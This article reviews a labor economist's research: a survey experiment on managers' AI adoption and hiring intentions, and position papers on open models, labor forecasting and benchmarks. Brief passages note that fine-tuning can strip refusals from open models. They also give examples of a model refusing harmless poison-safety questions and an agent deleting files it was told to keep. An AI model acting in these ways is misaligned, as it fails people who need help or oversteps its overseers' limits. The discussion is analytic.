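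The researchers recruited about 2,000 managers, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom, through the online survey platform Prolific. Each manager watched one of three videos of about two minutes. One summarized evidence that AI raises productivity, one summarized evidence that it displaces workers, and a neutral one described the main AI companies. The managers then answered questions about adopting AI, advocating for it at work, and hiring. The researchers had settled on their main outcomes three days before the survey opened, as the public registration shows (Dominski 2025, *AI Adoption, Manager Beliefs, and Hiring Intentions*), so they could not pick the most striking ones afterward.

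The video about displacement lowered managers' intention to adopt AI, and their willingness to advocate for it, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two in three managers who watched it scored below the neutral group's average, compared with about one in two in the neutral group. That is a large effect for a two-minute video. The video also lowered staffing intentions by 0.2 standard deviations, mainly among the Americans. It did not change managers' willingness to speak up for hiring or against layoffs.

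After learning that AI can replace workers, managers wanted less AI and fewer employees. This is surprising because replacing workers can save wages, so if managers saw AI mainly as a substitute for labor, they should have wanted more AI and fewer employees.

The video about higher productivity had no significant average effect. Merritt and colleagues think this is because most managers already knew about AI's benefits. Before the videos, over 70 percent felt positive about AI, and nearly three-quarters said their teams used it at least a few times a week. But the productivity video raised advocacy by about 0.2 standard deviations among managers whose teams seldom used AI.

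The displacement video made managers see fewer benefits in AI and more risks. These changed beliefs account for about 70 percent of the drop in planned adoption but little of the drop in staffing plans, which the researchers suggest came from a general sense of uncertainty. Some managers may instead have taken a video about companies cutting staff as a sign of hard times, and planned to hire less regardless of what they thought of AI.

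The earlier experiment on regulation raises a similar doubt. A worrying message about AI also reduced managers' plans to adopt it, even when the message only reminded them of existing law. Perhaps almost any worrying message would reduce those plans. Showing another group of managers a video about an AI problem unrelated to jobs, such as its errors, would have helped to determine whether job losses matter in particular.

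Both studies measured intentions, which are weaker evidence than actions. Respondents can say they are unlikely to adopt AI without consequence, and some may give the answer they think the researchers want. The managers answered within minutes of watching, before the impression could fade. At work they also face budgets, competitors and their own bosses, and about 75 percent reported moderate or strong support for AI from their executives. Merritt and colleagues conclude that middle managers "can be decisive bottlenecks, or bridges", but they did not observe any decisions to adopt AI or to hire. They list observing such decisions as their first priority for future research.

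### Public statements on AI and jobs

Notre Dame called the fear of robots taking jobs "overly pessimistic" in its headline about Lee's study of American factories. One trade publication's version of the story, quoted on his Keough School of Global Affairs news page, mentioned ChatGPT alongside the finding. His research gives no basis for that link, because the study concerned industrial robots, which do physical work, while the tasks most exposed to chatbots are in writing and analysis.

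ABC News asked Lee about President Trump's plan to create manufacturing jobs at a time when technology investors close to Trump were funding robots that would do the work. Lee described the views of these investors and some of Trump's trade advisers as "opposed". In an opinion article, he urged Trump's economists to study what had happened in Japan and South Korea.

His comments on AI have been more guarded than the headline about robots. He told CNN that automated ordering at drive-through restaurants could mean fewer jobs, or only part-time work, for employees. Counts of employees do not capture such cuts in hours, a problem that also affected his research on nursing homes. His study with Dominski looked for cuts in hours and found a small effect of about 18 minutes less work a week for each 10 points of exposure. The effect was statistically significant only with GPT-4o's scores.

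## Position papers on open models, labor forecasting and benchmarks

Since 2024, Lee has also co-authored three position papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a major AI research conference and an unusual venue for a labor economist. Position papers argue for a view about a field instead of reporting a new experiment. These three discuss whether developers should publish their AI models, who should forecast AI's effects on work, and whether AI researchers rely too heavily on standard tests.

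A longer version of the paper on open models has 25 authors, with Lee second to last, and the paper on benchmarks has 12, with Lee eighth. Two Oxford researchers, Philip Torr and Fazl Barez, signed both. The benchmarks paper does not specify who contributed what, and the longer paper on open models includes a disclaimer that its authors may not all share every view in it. Lee's signature therefore shows broad support for the groups' arguments, not authorship of any one point.

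### Open models

The developer of an open model publishes its trained parameters, and sometimes its code and data, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own computers and change it. People can use a closed model only through an app or a programming interface.

*Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open Source Generative AI* (2024) favors releasing models responsibly for the time being. The paper defines the near, medium and long term by the state of the technology rather than by dates. In the near term, people experiment with existing kinds of AI. In the medium term, they adopt it widely and scale it up, but its capabilities don't radically improve. The long term begins with an advance that makes AI dramatically more capable.

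A developer can release some parts of a model and withhold others. Meta, for example, released the design and parameters of Llama 2 but not the code it used to train the model on human preferences. The researchers therefore graded the openness of each part separately, from 1 (unavailable to outsiders) to 5 (usable by anyone without restriction). The grades in between depend on the license, which earns a point for each of five permissions: to use the part for research, to use it commercially, to modify it, to copyright the result, and to publish the result under a different license. A license that allowed only research and modification would earn two points, giving the part a grade of 3.

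They applied the scale to 40 language models from 2019 to 2023, chosen mostly for their user ratings, citations and downloads. Developers opened the parameters and the code for running the models about as often as they kept them closed. They were much more secretive about training data and safety tests. Outsiders could therefore test many of the models themselves, but they often could not repeat the developers' tests.

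One argument for open models is that they give companies more control. A company that builds a product on a closed model depends on an owner who can change or withdraw the model without warning. The company can adapt an open model to a specialty, or to a language that large developers neglect. Open models also help scientists, because developers of closed models often withhold the probabilities assigned to each possible next word, which are useful for studying how a model works.

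The part on work and inequality is closest to Lee's own subject. The researchers expect AI to narrow the productivity gap between weaker and stronger workers, but they also see a serious risk that call-center workers and programmers in poor countries will lose their jobs. Closed models are often too expensive for companies there and handle local languages badly, so these countries could lose jobs without gaining useful tools. Open models would let local developers build their own tools.

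This argument is incomplete, because an open model that works well in the local language can also replace local call-center workers more cheaply. Whether it replaces or complements them depends on how employers use it and on demand, not on its license. Cost is also a problem. The parameters are free, but running the model takes staff and computers. The researchers write that larger corporations can generally bear these costs and save money. Small companies in poor countries are the least able to bear them.

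### The debate over releasing them

The longer paper, *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), makes the bolder claim that the benefits of open models outweigh the risks overall. Both papers warn that new regulation could endanger open development, but the longer paper's survey of laws is more reassuring. It describes the European Union's AI Act as requiring only transparency from most open developers, with further duties for models that the law classes as a systemic risk.

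If a company discovers that its closed model helps people run scams, it can fix the model or switch it off for everyone. Once people have downloaded an open model, the company can publish a safer version but cannot withdraw the old one or make anyone switch. Eiras and colleagues count this as a net drawback of open models. They also claim a benefit, that honest developers cannot lose access to an open model, but criminals keep their access for the same reason.

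Safeguards raise a similar problem. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the parameters can train the model further until it stops refusing. Permission to modify a model, which earns a point on the openness scale, makes this easy.

Eiras and colleagues generally favor regulating what people do with models rather than the development of open models. They would free developers from liability for illegal uses, unless a developer had built the model to encourage them. They also argue that existing ways of reducing risk make some dangers smaller than they seem. This approach is reasonable for scams and harassment, where the harm in each case is limited and the police can pursue the offender afterward. It is a poor way to handle a rare catastrophe, because punishing the offender would not undo the harm.

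The longer paper nevertheless also supports open release in the long term, even for artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Eiras and colleagues argue that openness would let more researchers work on making such systems do what people intend, and would keep power from concentrating in a few hands. There is reason to doubt so firm a conclusion, because they also call the debate about the risks of such systems highly speculative, and because an openly released model cannot be recalled, which matters more as models become more capable.

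Open models have spread widely since then. In a 2026 ICML position paper, Shaina Raza and colleagues report that model-sharing sites now host millions of models and related files, and that a single model can lead to many adapted versions. Developers evidently want the flexibility that the 2024 papers promised. But the original developer cannot fix the adapted copies, so their growing number also strengthens the objection.

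The shorter 2024 paper defends open release only for the period before AI becomes dramatically more capable, and it sets no threshold for when that period ends. This omission matters more now, because the best models of 2026 can do far more than those of 2023. Someone could accept every argument in the paper and still conclude that it no longer applies to the most capable models.

### Forecasting AI's effects on work

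*Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem* (2026) is the closest of the three papers to Lee's own research. It argues that machine learning researchers should treat labor forecasting as one of their own scientific problems, not only as a social or ethical question. Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) made a related appeal a year earlier in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, urging the safety field to pay attention to people's livelihoods and support workers as work changes. The 2026 paper adds the technical reason that labor forecasting involves difficulties machine learning researchers already study.

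The forecasts it calls for cover tasks, workflows, employment, productivity, wages and inequality, over different lengths of time. Each needs its own forecast because they can move in opposite directions. For example, the more automated Japanese nursing homes employed more caregivers, though a forecaster who looked only at tasks would have expected fewer.

One obstacle is that the data go out of date. A forecasting model is trained on past data, so it works best when the future resembles the past. Records from 2023 are a poor guide to how people work with agents that complete long projects by themselves, because they show how people worked with early chatbots. Machine learning researchers call such a change distribution shift. Dominski and Lee's five stages of AI were one way to allow for it.

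Forecasts can also change the behavior they are meant to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on this problem, uses a function D(θ) to represent the data that appear once people use a model with parameters θ. Unlike in ordinary forecasting, these data depend on the model, so retraining it on them gives a new θ, which changes the data again.

*Performative Learning Theory* (2026) illustrates this with German employment records from 1975 to 2017. A model predicts which job seekers will stay unemployed, and an employment agency offers training to those at high risk. Suppose the model flags 300 people, all of whom would have stayed unemployed without training, and training gets 120 of them into work. The forecast now looks wrong for 40 percent of them because the training worked. If the agency retrains the model on these results, the model will put the risk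 for similar people at 60 percent instead of 100. The agency may then stop training them, and more of them will stay unemployed. In the German example, the more people the agency trained, the less reliable the predictions became.

A forecast about AI could help shrink a whole occupation. If a well-publicized study predicts that AI will replace translators, students may choose other degrees and agencies may stop hiring, so the number of translators could fall even if AI did the work badly. Lee's video experiment gives some evidence that news of job losses can lead managers to plan for fewer staff. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts, for example by persuading a government to pay for retraining.

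The paper proposes a research agenda for using machine learning to make these forecasts. Machine learning researchers can help because they often learn what new models can do before economists do, and they have methods for handling data that change. But better prediction alone cannot show what AI caused. Dominski and Lee's result depended on what they adjusted for, and a more accurate algorithm would not show which adjustments are right.

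Forecasters also have little history to learn from, because chatbots have spread through the economy only once. Even specialists disagree about what has happened so far. Chandar (2025) wrote of "enormous uncertainty" in *AI and Labor Markets*, although he had co-written one of the first large studies to find signs that AI was hurting entry-level workers.

### What benchmarks may miss

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field judges research too much by benchmark scores and so loses ideas that would prove useful only later. The co-authors include Peter Norvig of Google, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. ICML selected the paper for an oral presentation, according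 to Princeton University (2026).

They borrow the idea of exaptation from biology, where a trait that evolved for one purpose later serves another. Bones that once worked the jaw, for example, became part of the mammalian ear. People can also find second uses for ideas, but only if someone keeps working on them in the meantime. Benchmarks make that harder because a new method has to compete immediately with older ones that engineers have spent years tuning.

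One of their examples is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Engineers designed these chips to draw images quickly, and their ability to do many calculations at once later made it practical to train large neural networks. The example shows that a tool can turn out to have a second use, but it is weak evidence about benchmarks, because the video game market funded GPUs and the chips never depended on the approval of AI researchers.

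The history of neural networks is a better example. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, a rival method called the support vector machine scored higher on the benchmarks of the day, and most of the field moved to it. In 1997, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published the LSTM, a neural network for sequences such as speech. It gathered citations slowly for about a decade but later powered voice assistants. With more data, better training methods and GPUs, neural networks became the basis of modern AI.

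But a benchmark also ended the neglect of neural networks. In 2012, a neural network trained on GPUs did so well on ImageNet, a test of recognizing objects in photographs, that researchers quickly returned to the method. Without a shared test, they might have argued for years longer. Lotfi and colleagues similarly concede that benchmarks in machine translation long held back neural methods before confirming that they were better.

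Lotfi and colleagues think the problem is worst in research on alignment and safety. Whether an AI system is safe, or aligned with human values, depends on standards that people have to work out and often dispute, unlike whether a photograph shows a bird. Decades of experience suggest that higher scores on tests of ability usually reflect real progress, but nobody has established the same for safety scores, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests. A model that refused every question about poisons would score well on that measure but would not help a parent whose child had just swallowed bleach. They also warn that governments are starting to write benchmarks into AI rules, which are much harder to change than researchers' habits.

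Tushita Jha, Rory Švarc and Mateusz Bagiński take a similar view of alignment in another 2026 position paper listed by ICML, arguing that a measure can promote alignment in one sense of the word and work against it in another. The contrast with tests of ability is still overstated, because many safety questions have plain answers, such as whether a model gave someone working instructions for a weapon, or whether an agent deleted files it had been told to leave alone. Benchmarks can test for such behavior reasonably well, even if they cannot establish what alignment means.

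Lotfi and colleagues would keep benchmarks, but they propose that conferences rank papers in several ways and accept the best from each ranking. A conference with room for 100 papers might choose 50 for their results and 50 for their novelty. Among papers of nearly equal merit, it could choose partly at random, because hurried reviewers tend to favor whatever is easiest to check and so make the same mistakes. They also want more credit for thoughtful reviewing and long-term funding for exploratory work, with time limits and later checks on its results.

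Lotfi and colleagues agree that benchmarks guided the field to today's language models, but argue that they did so by selecting among ideas that already existed. Neural networks were among those ideas only because a few researchers had kept working on them through two long slumps in support for AI. The group doubts that safety research has a similar stock of ideas.

The objection that nobody can observe a lost idea is harder to answer. Lotfi and colleagues compare the problem to conservation, where people protect many species without knowing which will turn out to matter. They also cite an analysis of 110,000 AI papers by Klinger and colleagues, which found that the range of topics had stopped growing, though they admit that computing costs and industry influence may explain part of this.

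The ideas that Lotfi and colleagues use as their main examples all survived, however. Even the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, an influential method for producing images, was accepted by its conference, although one reviewer doubted that it was strong enough. The evidence therefore supports just as well the milder conclusion that benchmarks delay good ideas without destroying them. Lotfi and colleagues answer that if they are wrong, their reforms would cause only some inefficiency. That is probably true of a small trial, such as a partial lottery at one conference, but less clearly true of moving a large share of research funding to work that nobody yet knows how to judge.
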